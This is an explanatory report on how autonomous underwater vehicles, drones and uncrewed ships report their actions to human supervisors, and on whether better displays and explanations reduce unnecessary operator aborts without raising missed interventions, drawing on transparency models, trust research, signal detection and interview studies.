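# How autonomous systems report their actions and intentions to human operators, and whether better reports reduce unnecessary intervention

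## What a shared operating picture shows, and what an unnecessary intervention is

An autonomous vehicle carries out a mission without anyone steering it. Its software chooses each action based on the mission plan and sensor data. A human operator supervises from a distance, usually watching the vehicle as a symbol on a map with some status readings beside it, and can redirect, override or stop it. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, examines how the vehicle should report its actions, reasons and next steps to the operator. A report can be anything from a coloured symbol to a sentence in a chat window. Designers hope that better reports will keep operators from interrupting vehicles that are working properly, but the same reports could also keep them from interrupting vehicles that are failing.

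Suppose an underwater vehicle is travelling from one survey area to the next when it leaves its line and starts to spiral upward. The operator sees only the track and knows of nothing in the plan that would explain this, so he suspects a fault and aborts the mission. The vehicle was going up to get a GPS fix. Satellite signals don't reach it underwater, so its software estimates its position there and uses a fix at the surface to correct the estimate. If the operator had waited, the vehicle would have taken its fix, gone back down and carried on.

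The abort is hypothetical, but the manoeuvre is routine. *Guidance of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle in Special Situations* (2017) lists "GPS Update" among the ordinary manoeuvres of a mission plan, along with following a track. In *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) describe how a GPS behaviour interrupts the transit, the vehicle stays at the surface until it receives a position update, and the transit resumes. They write that if nobody communicates the reason for the switch, an experienced operator could think of several possible reasons, while a novice might not be able to guess at one. They expect this to lower trust and lead to "unnecessary mission interruptions".

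Other researchers in the same circle, at Heriot-Watt University and the marine software company SeeByte, make similar remarks. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) want vehicles to communicate their reasoning partly to avoid "unnecessary costly aborts". In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues warn that a valid behaviour may confuse the operator and lead to an abort. They cite *Trust Triggers for Multimodal Command and Control Interfaces* (Hastie, Liu and Patron, 2017), whose main findings are about trust and understanding, not the number of aborts. These researchers know the vehicles well and the problem is plausible, but they raise it as part of the argument for a better interface and give no figures, so how often such aborts happen is an open question.

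### What is on the screen

The operator's map is often one view of a larger display shared by several headquarters. Military doctrine calls this a common operational picture, or common operating picture. The US Department of Defense's official definition, as quoted in Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003), is "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command." The Williams Foundation, an Australian defence think tank, quoted the same wording in a 2017 essay that plays devil's advocate against the concept.

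Staff once prepared such a picture by putting symbols on a paper map; command-and-control software now assembles it from many feeds. It normally shows:

- the positions of friendly forces and the known positions of enemy ones
- the position and condition of important infrastructure, such as bridges and roads
- for an unmanned vehicle, its latest reported position and often its planned route
- some indication of status, such as battery level or a fault warning

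The people who view a shared operating picture range from a senior commander to the crew of a single unit. Civilian services use such pictures too. JESIP's *Common operating picture*, guidance for the British emergency services, describes an overview of an incident that command and coordinating groups share so that they can make decisions together.

SeeTrack, SeeByte's commercial interface for underwater vehicles, is one example. Robb and colleagues describe it as a map with a status table. Before launch, the operator enters objectives, such as two areas to survey and an object to revisit. The software then calculates a "rehearsal track" for each vehicle and draws it on the map. The operator can accept the tracks or move objectives from one vehicle to another.

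### Why a track does not reveal an intention

A position symbol records where the vehicle was at the last update, and a string of them gives its path. The same path can follow from quite different decisions. An upward track in mid-mission could mean any of these:

- The vehicle is getting a GPS fix. In a sample dialogue from Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, the fix comes at the start of a survey, to improve the quality of the data.
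- It is moving to the depth at which its plan allows it to travel safely, 5 metres in the same dialogue.
- The mission is over and the vehicle is coming up for collection.
- It has sprung a leak. In the control scheme of *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (2018), a leak sets an abort flag, and the vehicle drops a weight, rises and stays at the surface until someone picks it up. The leak may even stop as the pressure falls, but the flag stays set.

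With a good track, an operator might be able to distinguish a vehicle rising after dropping a weight from one in a controlled spiral, but underwater tracks are seldom that good. *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2011), a review for Canada's defence research agency, found that position data commonly arrived tens of seconds late and could be inaccurate, and that some vehicles sent no more than a "heartbeat", a signal that they were still running. Equipment has improved since, but the physical limits on underwater communication remain. A SeeByte article in Hydro International (2020) contrasts underwater vehicles with a hobbyist's drone, which can cheaply stream its GPS position and high-definition video to the ground.

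A planned route on the map is of limited help to operators. Robb and colleagues explain that the route is provisional in SeeByte's Neptune software. A vehicle may leave the displayed route at any time and take on a different objective, for example because currents change or a sensor detects something new. The software is designed to make such changes, so a departure from the route is weak evidence of a fault.

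Sometimes, though, a vehicle leaves its path because of a fault. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a vehicle's lower rudder before launch. The language model that planned the route set turns with a 4-metre radius. The researchers estimated that without the rudder the vehicle could turn no tighter than about 10 metres, so it ran wide at the first bend. The onboard software raised a fault flag once the vehicle had been more than 3.0 metres off its path for five consecutive readings. The largest deviation on a fault-free run was 2.8 metres. A person watching a symbol on a chart would have had little chance of judging by eye where normal deviation ended and a fault began.

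Operators can also misunderstand why a vehicle has not done something. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) gives the reverse of the GPS case. The operator notices that the vehicle has not taken a fix for some time and asks why. The mission's rules forbid GPS fixes during that transit. A map does not show such a rule, and an operator used to missions without it might well suspect a broken receiver.

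The difficulty also arises on the surface. Lynch notes in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that people who supervise uncrewed ships from shore lose the physical cues they would have had on board, so they depend more on the technology.

### One display, several understandings

A common operating picture gives everyone the same information, but they may interpret it differently. Suppose the vehicle's operator, the survey manager and an officer at a headquarters ashore all watch the same spiral. The operator may know that this type of vehicle surfaces for position fixes. The survey manager sees lost time, and the officer, who has never worked with the vehicle, thinks something is going wrong.

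Defence officials had seen this problem by 2003, when Nextgov reported a move toward a "user-defined" picture. An official named Guthrie said the goal was for everybody to understand what was happening, which is different from giving everyone the same view. Definitions have loosened accordingly. Militerm, Estonia's database of defence terms, gives two definitions in its entry *COP*, last changed in July 2023. One uses the "single identical display" wording, while in the other the picture is "tailored to the user's requirements" and only the underlying data are common. ALSA, a US centre that writes tactical guidance for all the armed services, also describes users filtering a shared database into their own views.

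Tailoring helps with clutter, but it can't show operators why the vehicle is spiralling if the reason was never recorded in the database.

### Supervision, awareness and explanation

The operator in the GPS case supervises "on the loop", which means the system acts unless the person steps in. Ho and colleagues call this arrangement management by exception. In the alternative they describe, management by consent, the automation asks permission before each task. The vehicle would then have requested approval to surface, and the operator would have learned of its plan from the request. On the loop, the operator may first learn of the decision from the spiral, and then has to judge an action already under way.

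To judge it well, the operator needs situation awareness. Robb and colleagues use the standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Here the map is enough for the operator to perceive that the vehicle is rising. Comprehension would be knowing that it is rising for a fix. Projection would be expecting it to dive again afterwards, so the operator would know that a vehicle still on the surface long after it should have its fix probably has some other problem. JESIP's guidance uses plainer questions for much the same three levels (what has happened, so what, and what might happen in the future).

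These judgements depend on the operator's mental model, their idea of what the system does and how. *Explainable Autonomy* separates the functional side of this model (the vehicle surfaces for fixes) from the structural side (how the software triggers them). An operator who has only the functional side can still watch the vehicle spiral without alarm. Hastie and colleagues found that perceived trust in an underwater vehicle was associated with the clarity of the user's mental model, and that events such as anomalous sensor readings shifted trust appropriately. These findings are encouraging, but a person can feel more trust without making better decisions about when to abort.

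Transparency is how much of the system's state, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty the operator can see. Researchers divide it into levels, which this report covers with the theory. An explanation is a report that gives the reason for an action, a change of plan or a failure to act. *Explainable Autonomy* treats the capacity to explain as one facet of a transparent system, though each can occur without much of the other. For example, a screen that plots the vehicle's growing position error against the limit that triggers a GPS fix is transparent on that point, and an attentive operator could work out from it why the vehicle is surfacing. A message that reads "surfacing for GPS fix" explains the ascent but shows nothing else about the system.

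The software that explains a decision may also be separate from the software that made it. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) observe in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that some machine-learning methods are so opaque that they may need an extra layer of processing to make their results interpretable. Several of the programs that explain underwater vehicles' decisions work this way. The extra layer can misdescribe the decision, and an operator who reads a fluent but wrong explanation may be worse off than one who reads none.

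### The four outcomes

Whether an intervention was needed and whether the operator made one are separate facts, and together they give four outcomes.

| | Operator intervenes | Operator leaves the vehicle alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention needed** | Correct intervention: the operator recalls a vehicle that has lost a rudder and cannot follow its route | Missed intervention: the operator takes the same vehicle's drift for a planned detour |
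| **Intervention not needed** | Unnecessary intervention: the operator aborts during a GPS fix | Correct restraint: the vehicle takes its fix and resumes the transit |

An unnecessary intervention is an override, takeover or abort when the system would have done acceptably if left alone. This is hard to judge in practice because, once the operator has aborted and a crew has winched the vehicle aboard, nobody can see how the rest of its transit would have gone. Field records can therefore show that an abort happened but leave it unclear whether it was necessary.

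Simulation gets round this, since the experimenter knows what is wrong with the vehicle. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) shows how the scoring can work. Its test cases shift the vehicle's centre of gravity, which pushes the nose down, and the elevators (the horizontal control surfaces) have to compensate. For each case the researchers calculate

$$\chi = \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta x_{\text{knee}}(U)}$$

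where $\Delta x$ is the size of the shift and $\Delta x_{\text{knee}}(U)$ marks the limit of what the elevators can correct at speed $U$. If $\chi$ is below 1, the vehicle still has enough control. In a case that occurs during a descent at 1.45 metres per second, where the limit is 4 centimetres, the right answer is to continue. The vehicle has a real fault in that case and an abort would still be unnecessary, so "is something wrong?" is a poor stand-in for "should I step in?". The decision-makers in this study are language models and not human operators, but the same scoring would work for people. What counts as acceptable also depends on the mission, and the study accordingly states the acceptable operational risk along with each problem.

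Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Ho and colleagues summarise earlier research on automation, which found that operators with too little trust supervise more closely than they need to, take on extra work and sometimes give up on the technology, while those with too much trust become complacent and lose situation awareness. The operator has to trust the vehicles to adapt on their own and still notice when one fails. Anything that makes operators more reluctant to intervene, including a reassuring message, will tend to cut unnecessary interventions and add missed ones, unless it also helps them recognise when intervention is needed.

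Counting interventions is not enough to determine whether better reports reduce unnecessary ones. Suppose an operator sees 100 surprising manoeuvres in a season, of which 90 are harmless and 10 need correction.

| | Harmless manoeuvres interrupted (of 90) | Failures corrected (of 10) | Total interventions | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 30 | 9 | 39 | 1 |
| New display A | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
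| New display B | 13 | 6 | 19 | 4 |

Both new displays cut interventions by about half. Display A helps the operator recognise harmless manoeuvres. Display B makes the operator slower to act whether or not the vehicle is failing, and three more failing vehicles go uncorrected. If a study reported only the total number of interventions, the displays would appear equal, and an operator who never looked at the screen and so never intervened would appear better than both. Whether 17 fewer needless aborts justify three extra failures depends on what a lost vehicle and a lost day of survey each cost, which is a question of where the operator should set the threshold for intervening.

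A fall in interventions is therefore good only if missed interventions do not rise. That standard applies to every study in the following sections. A study meets it only in part if it counts only unnecessary interventions or only missed ones, or if it counts neither and instead records how well operators said they understood the vehicle.

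## Theory: how a report can change the decision to intervene

When an operator sees a vehicle leave its course, they have to judge how likely it is that something needs correcting, and whether that likelihood is high enough to act on. A report improves this judgement if a failing vehicle would have sent a different report from a working one. If both would have sent the same report, it can still calm or alarm the operator, and so change how often they intervene, but it doesn't help them identify which vehicles need stopping.

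### Three levels of transparency

Most of the theory in human factors concerns what the display should contain. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the SAT model, a common starting point. An "agent" here is any vehicle or program that acts with some independence. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness into three levels of information about the agent. The right-hand column below applies them to the GPS fix, with invented readings.

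| Level | What the operator gets | In the GPS-fix case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Transit to Area 2 interrupted. Climbing for GPS fix. Depth 22 m." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Estimated position error 16 m, limit 15 m. Mission rules allow fixes on this leg." |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "Surface at 14:20. Fix between 14:23 and 14:27. Back on route by 14:40." |

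The level 1 message would probably have prevented the abort in the GPS case, but the operator would have had to trust it without evidence. Level 2 gives him a way to check it. If the estimated error were 3 metres against a limit of 15, there would be little apparent reason to climb for a GPS fix, and he would have grounds for doubt. Level 3 lets him know roughly when waiting stops being reasonable, so he can wait at 14:20.

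A map can show some of this information. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype control interface, FLEX-IT, that draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms the plan. Reasons are harder to show on a map because a constraint such as a limit on position error has no location. For such abstract constraints, Chen and colleagues relay suggestions from Kilgore and Voshell. One is to enlarge the icons of vehicles that could reach a target soonest and use opacity to show how well each suits the task, so that the operator can quickly see why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle. Another is to show fuel as a row of blocks with a red line at the reserve. A similar bar could show the GPS position error growing toward its limit.

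In Endsley's account each level of awareness builds on the one below, whereas the SAT levels are separable. Chen and colleagues expect that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. Showing only these saves reading time, which matters because they also expect workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen. But without level 2 the operator cannot check whether the stated action makes sense.

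### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from the working relationship between a person and a robot whose tasks depend on each other. They derive three requirements for it:

- Observability: each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task and surroundings, available to the other. The other party must also be able to interpret them.
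- Predictability: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on them when planning its own.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, through commands or through gentler means such as suggestions and warnings.

An operator can have any of these without the others. A vehicle that surfaces every hour is predictable even if it sends no messages. One that surfaces whenever its position error reaches a limit may use its time better, but the operator can't predict when it will surface unless the display shows the error.

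Chen and colleagues say an interface should offer directability, but they don't include it among the SAT levels. It matters for unnecessary aborts because an operator whose only command is "abort" must either ignore a mild doubt or end the mission. A command such as "wait at the surface and send a full status report" would let him act on the doubt without ending the mission. He might then intervene more often, but each unnecessary intervention would do less harm.

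Johnson and colleagues say that designers should aim for enough of all three, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. How much is enough depends on the decisions the operator has to make.

### Explaining before the mission or after it

An operator who supervises several vehicles is busiest when one of them does something unexpected, so an explanation sent at that moment competes for attention with the event it explains. An underwater vehicle may also have no usable link at that moment. The operator can receive much of the information in the SAT model at a quieter time.

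Suppose the briefing before launch covers the planned legs, the error limit that triggers a fix and the legs on which the rules forbid fixes. Forty-five minutes into an hour-long transit, the operator then has a fair idea, without any message, of where the vehicle is, why it is there and what it will do next. When it climbs, he already has a likely reason. The vehicle need only report departures from the plan, which suits a slow acoustic link. The operator then has to take silence to mean that all is well, so he also needs a regular signal that the link is working.

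A briefing can't give the operator the vehicle's current state or uncertainty. It also goes out of date when the software replans during the mission, as SeeByte's Neptune does. The software's rules for choosing a route may change less than the route, so a briefing on why the vehicle changes its plan is likely to stay useful for longer than one on the plan itself.

An explanation given after the mission can correct the operator's mental model, though it comes too late to save a survey he has already aborted. If he learns from the log that the vehicle spiralled to get a GPS fix because its estimated error had reached 15 metres, he is less likely to abort the next time. Designers could learn from the same review that a rule they thought was obvious surprised the operator.

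### The threshold for stepping in

How sure the operator should be before intervening depends on the losses from the two possible errors, not on any of the above. Let $p$ be the probability of a fault, meaning that the manoeuvre needs correction. A vehicle with a defect it can cope with counts as healthy. Let $U$ be the loss from an unnecessary intervention and $M$ the loss from a missed one, each measured against the right decision in the same situation.

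If the operator intervenes, he pays $U$ whenever there is no fault, so his expected cost is $(1-p)U$. If he leaves the vehicle alone, he pays $M$ whenever there is one, so his expected cost is $pM$. Intervening is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,U < p\,M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{U}{U+M}$$

How likely a fault must be before the operator should step in depends only on how bad a missed fault is relative to an unnecessary intervention. If the two are equally bad, the operator should step in when a fault is more likely than not. If losing the vehicle is 20 times as bad as losing a day of survey, the operator should step in at any probability above $1/21$, or about 0.048.

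*Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies the same kind of expected-value reasoning to a related problem, whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The inputs are each one's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and losses from wrong ones, and how often failures occur.

By this threshold, the operator who aborted during the GPS fix made a reasonable decision given what the display showed him. If one surprising manoeuvre in ten is a fault, and he has nothing else to go on, his $p$ is 0.1. That is twice the threshold, so he should abort every time, even though most of these aborts will turn out to be unnecessary.

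### Two reports with the same effect on unnecessary interventions

This example uses invented figures. An operator sees 100 surprising manoeuvres, 10 of which are faults, with $U=1$ and $M=20$. Without a report, he intervenes in all 100, which corrects every fault but interrupts 90 healthy vehicles, for a total loss of 90. If he never intervened, he would miss all 10 faults, for a total loss of 200.

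Suppose the display can show the message "GPS fix". With one version of the software, the message appears in 81 of the 90 harmless cases and in 2 of the 10 faults. Of the 83 manoeuvres with the message, 2 are faults, a share of 0.024. This is below the threshold, so the operator does not intervene. Of the 17 without it, 8 are faults, a share of 0.47, so he intervenes.

With another version, the message again appears in 81 harmless cases, but in 9 of the 10 faults, perhaps because the software attaches it to any ascent that begins in mid-transit. The share of faults among manoeuvres with the message is then $9/90$, or 0.1, the same as before the operator read it. He should therefore ignore the message and keep intervening, whereas if he believes it, he leaves nine failing vehicles alone.

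| | Unnecessary interventions | Missed interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report, operator always intervenes | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Message in 81 harmless cases and 2 faults | 9 | 2 | 9 + 40 = 49 |
| Message in 81 harmless cases and 9 faults, believed | 9 | 9 | 9 + 180 = 189 |

Both messages cut unnecessary interventions from 90 to 9, but one nearly halves the total cost and the other more than doubles it. Believing such a message lowers the total cost only if it appears in four or fewer of the ten faults. At four, the total cost is 89, slightly less than with no report, and at five it is 109.

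A good report can increase unnecessary interventions if operators were previously intervening too little. Suppose a missed fault costs only 5, which puts the threshold at $1/6$. Without a report, an operator should leave every vehicle alone, since the 0.1 probability of a fault is below the threshold, and the ten missed faults cost him 50. With the more accurate message, he intervenes in the 17 cases where it is absent. His cost falls to 19, but his unnecessary interventions rise from zero to nine.

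The threshold also shows why it matters whether a report gives a probability or odds. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, while the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks large. With $U=1$ and $M=20$, the threshold is at odds of 20:1 against a fault. The operator should therefore intervene if a vehicle has a 95 per cent chance of being healthy but not if it has a 99 per cent chance, even though few people would feel much difference between those numbers on a screen.

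For military use, they recommend presenting outcomes as chances of success instead of chances of failure, citing evidence that people choose differently when the same odds are presented as losses. That advice may be sound for choosing between plans, but it carries a risk for supervisors, because "95 per cent likely to succeed" gives the same information as "5 per cent likely to fail" and may well make them slower to intervene. They also suggest using ranges or graphics instead of single probabilities and training operators to read extreme values, though they concede that the literature is far from clear on the best way to show uncertainty.

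### Telling cases apart, and being less inclined to act

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, has separate measures for the two effects in the example. Treat a fault as the signal and an intervention as the response. The hit rate $H$ is the share of faults in which the operator intervenes, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of harmless cases in which he does. Under the theory's usual assumptions,

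$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first quantity, $d'$, measures how well the operator tells faults from harmless manoeuvres. The second, $c$, measures reluctance to intervene at all.

With the accurate message, $H$ is 0.8 and $F$ is 0.1, so $d'$ is about 2.1 and $c$ is about 0.2. If the operator believes the inaccurate message, both rates are 0.1, so $d'$ is zero and $c$ is about 1.3. He is then much more reluctant to act and can't tell the cases apart. An experimenter needs both rates to calculate either $d'$ or $c$.

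Chen and colleagues label these outcomes the opposite way from this report. Their "signal" is automation that is working correctly, and a "hit" is an operator accepting it. Their "miss" is what this report calls an unnecessary intervention, and their "false alarm" is a missed intervention. Their table also adds a row to the usual four outcomes, for cases where the operator rightly overrides the automation but makes a wrong correction.

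### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences reliance, which is the person's behaviour, but reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and the time available. An operator may therefore abort a vehicle's task despite trusting it, or be too busy to step in when they distrust it.

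Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. The excessive and insufficient trust that Ho and colleagues describe are both failures of calibration. Excessive trust leads to misuse of the automation, and insufficient trust leads to disuse. Chen and colleagues therefore don't expect more transparency to produce more trust. If the display shows that a vehicle is unreliable, trust should fall.

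An operator whose trust is calibrated on average can still intervene unnecessarily. In the example above, an operator who believes that nine in ten surprising manoeuvres are harmless is perfectly calibrated, but still interrupts all 90 healthy vehicles. Lee and See name two further properties that this operator's trust lacks. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the system, or its capability at a particular moment. An operator whose trust is highly specific might trust the vehicle's depth control but doubt its navigation, and doubt the navigation more as the position error grows. The accurate "GPS fix" message supports this kind of trust, while the inaccurate one raises trust in healthy and failing vehicles alike.

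They also describe three bases for trust: the system's record (performance), how its algorithms work (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. An operator who knows only that the vehicle has come back from its last 20 missions has little to help him understand why it begins to spiral, but one who also knows how the software decides to seek a fix can make sense of it.

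People who are more trusting of automation do not always miss more of its failures. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. One result doesn't overturn the theory, but it is a reason not to infer missed interventions from a trust questionnaire.

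### When the right command comes too early

The threshold assumes that an intervention, once needed, works. Research on robot swarms, large groups of simple robots that coordinate with their neighbours, shows that a correct command can make matters worse if it arrives too soon. The operator may do best to leave the swarm alone until it has settled. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) called this "neglect benevolence" in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. The older idea of neglect tolerance, the length of time a person can ignore a robot before performance suffers, assumes instead that attention always helps.

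*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, from the same year, illustrates the mechanism with a simulated swarm. The operator sends one heading to 40 robots. Each robot misjudges its own orientation by a random amount, so they first set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot averages its heading with those of its neighbours, and after a while each connected group moves in the same direction. A new heading brings the errors back, and the averaging has to start again.

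A second command makes the robots stay between 1.5 and 3 metres apart, which spreads the swarm out and stops it from breaking up. But each robot estimates its neighbours' headings by watching them move, so the estimates become noisy when the neighbours are correcting their spacing. Heading errors were larger for the operators who gave this command most often, though their swarms also held together better.

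A swarm that has just received a heading looks disordered, much as a vehicle spiralling upward looks broken, and an operator who tries to correct it may prolong the disorder. Similarly, if the operator sends a single underwater vehicle to a new waypoint just before it gets its position fix, and the command cancels the fix, the vehicle will steer there from a position estimate that is already wrong.

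The threshold can allow for this. Let $R$ be the cost that remains when the operator intervenes in a real fault but does so badly or too soon. Intervening now costs $(1-p)U + pR$ on average, and the condition for doing so, as long as $R$ is smaller than $M$, becomes

$$p > \frac{U}{U+M-R}$$

With $U=1$, $M=20$ and $R=12$, the threshold rises from 0.048 to 0.111. If the probability of a fault is 0.1, the operator should now not intervene, even though a perfectly timed correction would have been worth making. In practice, the operator can also wait and decide again later, which is often the best choice if the fault develops slowly.

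An operator needs to know how the system will respond to a command in order to time it well. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* distinguishes two abilities needed to supervise a swarm: understanding its present state and predicting the effect of one's own input. A level 3 display that projects only what the vehicle will do if left alone supports only the first. In the GPS case, the display could support the second by showing a line such as "Abort now: recovery at 15:10, survey of Area 2 lost" before the operator confirms the command.

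### Whether operators decide this way

The threshold describes what an operator should do given the costs and the right probability, but real operators may not know that probability. To use the "GPS fix" message properly, the operator has to know how often it appears when a vehicle is failing, which is hard to learn from experience. If he aborts every time, he rarely finds out which aborts were needless. If he believes the message every time, he learns about its errors only by losing vehicles, and with ten faults in a season he may lose several before he notices a pattern.

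People also misjudge probabilities in ways that are hard to correct. Research reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that people tend to give too little weight to bad outcomes, misread very high and very low probabilities, and risk a larger loss later to avoid a certain one now. An abort is a certain loss because it loses the survey day. On that evidence, operators might abort too rarely, the opposite of what the researchers at Heriot-Watt and SeeByte fear. The theory doesn't establish which tendency is stronger in someone who is responsible for an expensive vehicle and has only a symbol and a line of text to judge by.

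## Interviews and rules: what operators need to be told

Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, sometimes get an alert that the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. One possible cause is a mode in which the aircraft prioritizes speed and temporarily disregards altitude. The aircraft will correct the error itself, so the pilot doesn't need to intervene. The same alert appears if the speed lever in the ground control station is set less than fully forward, which saves fuel, and in that case the aircraft will not correct the error. To find out which cause applies, the pilot has to check several other readings on separate displays.

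Cook and Smallman (2013) describe this alert in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research. It is a real counterpart to the invented "GPS fix" message, which appears during both harmless ascents and faults. They add that the system usually has the information a pilot needs to interpret such alerts, but designers haven't connected it to the alert. Interviews are good for finding gaps like this because the people who work around them every day can describe them exactly.

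### What 27 unmanned-systems experts described

Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on unmanned aircraft and boats over four months in 2012. All but one had worked as a vehicle operator, sensor operator or mission commander, and their experience ranged from 1 to 14 years. Two interviewers met one or two experts at a time and asked them to correct materials that the researchers had drafted. Different people took part in each stage:

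- Six experts revised a chart of the job's tasks, arranged under monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding.
- Thirteen experts from a commercial supplier of unmanned aircraft coloured in the chart to show how much of each task automation does now, and how much it should do in about 20 years, when one person might supervise several vehicles.
- Eight trainers from a US Air Force facility discussed what they would need to know about a problem that automation had detected.

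In the chart, whether a problem can be fixed and whether it needs fixing are separate judgements. The possible decisions include continuing with the current plan, which would be right for a vehicle that can cope with its fault.

The thirteen experts marked most present-day tasks as done entirely by people. For the future, they wanted automation to help much more with detecting and assessing problems, but they expected people to stay more involved in deciding what to do, particularly in critical events. Operators would then often have to act on problems they hadn't spotted themselves, so they would depend heavily on how the automation reported those problems.

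The trainers consistently wanted to see the general type of problem and its severity immediately. They were willing to look up other details, such as exactly how long the problem had lasted and how much longer it would continue. The main screen therefore does not have to show everything in the third level of the SAT model.

Some of the evidence comes from what operators did rather than what they said they wanted. They wrote starting values on their screens with dry-erase markers so that they could see how readings had changed. One trainer said it felt as if "90% of our training" was spent developing and teaching such work-arounds. Operators probably need the information if they go to this much trouble to get it.

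The interviews are old, and displays may have improved since. Cook and Smallman also concede that current operators can't fully picture a future supervisor's job and have little experience of trusting automation.

### Asking for examples instead of opinions

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, set out an interview method for people who design automated systems. Most of them worked at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Their "knowledge audit" asks experts for short, concrete examples of decisions, since people tend to give textbook answers to general questions. An interview takes about 90 minutes, and McDermott and colleagues recommend at least three to five experts for each role. The questions include:

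- When were you confused about what your system was doing?
- What do you want the automation to tell you as it works?
- Which anomalies worry you most?
- In which conditions does the system typically give unreliable information?

Many of the guide's examples come from interviews with US Army battalion staff about a proposed planning tool. Planners wanted to see the assumptions and inputs behind a result and the system's confidence level for its recommendations. One wanted to be able to override the tool's analysis because a dry creek bed on the route may be impassable after three days of rain. To decide whether to override it, he would need to know whether the analysis already accounted for the rain. These quotations illustrate the method and don't show how common each request was.

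The guide also gives results from a prototype that people had used, which are better evidence than reactions to a description. In July 2017, MITRE took part in an evaluation of Advanced IMPACT, a command-and-control system for unmanned vehicles. Operators gave vehicles ready-made tasks called plays, and a progress bar showed what the software was working on, for example "retrieving routes". The software could also start plays by itself. These appeared in the list, and the operator had to investigate why the software had started them.

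In the same prototype, a vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed. Adding a reason to each automatic play might prevent some unnecessary cancellations, but the operator would still need an alert when a sensor fails.

### Ship navigators and teams of drones

Koen van de Merwe studied collision avoidance at sea for his thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. He observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and analysed the international collision regulations, which determine how ships must give way. His method, goal-directed task analysis, breaks a job into goals, then into the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision needs. According to his slides (van de Merwe, 2023), he applied it both to navigation as crews do it now and to supervising an autonomous system, and checked the results in workshops with experts.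 The analysis of supervision is more speculative, because he had to infer what information supervisors would need from a job that the navigators were still doing themselves.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, arranged the resulting needs in four layers: what the system has perceived, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it plans to do. Suppose an autonomous ship holds its course as a fishing boat approaches. It may have worked out that the boat must give way, or it may not have detected the boat, and the supervisor sees the same straight track in both cases. If the display marks the vessels the system has detected, the supervisor can compare them with the radar and notice a missed boat in time to act. A display that showed only the system's reasoning could be misleading, because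 a system that has missed a boat can still reason correctly about everything else. Van de Merwe later tested such layers in an experiment with 34 navigators.

Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, wrote 17 questions for designers of missions in which several drones help emergency services. Four of them concern explanation:

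- In what concrete situations would people need a drone to explain itself?
- Why does it need to explain itself at that point?
- What information must the explanation include?
- When might a person override the drone's decision because of the explanation, and how?

The researchers developed the questions from five scenarios, including a river rescue with firefighters from South Bend, Indiana, and a man-overboard search discussed with the US Navy. They then tried the questions on a sixth scenario, a burning building, but answered them themselves, drawing on earlier brainstorming sessions with the firefighters. They acknowledge this limitation and plan to use the questions in live sessions. The paper therefore shows how to look for information needs, but not how common those needs are among designers or firefighters. Experiments have since tested explanations for multi-drone missions on users.

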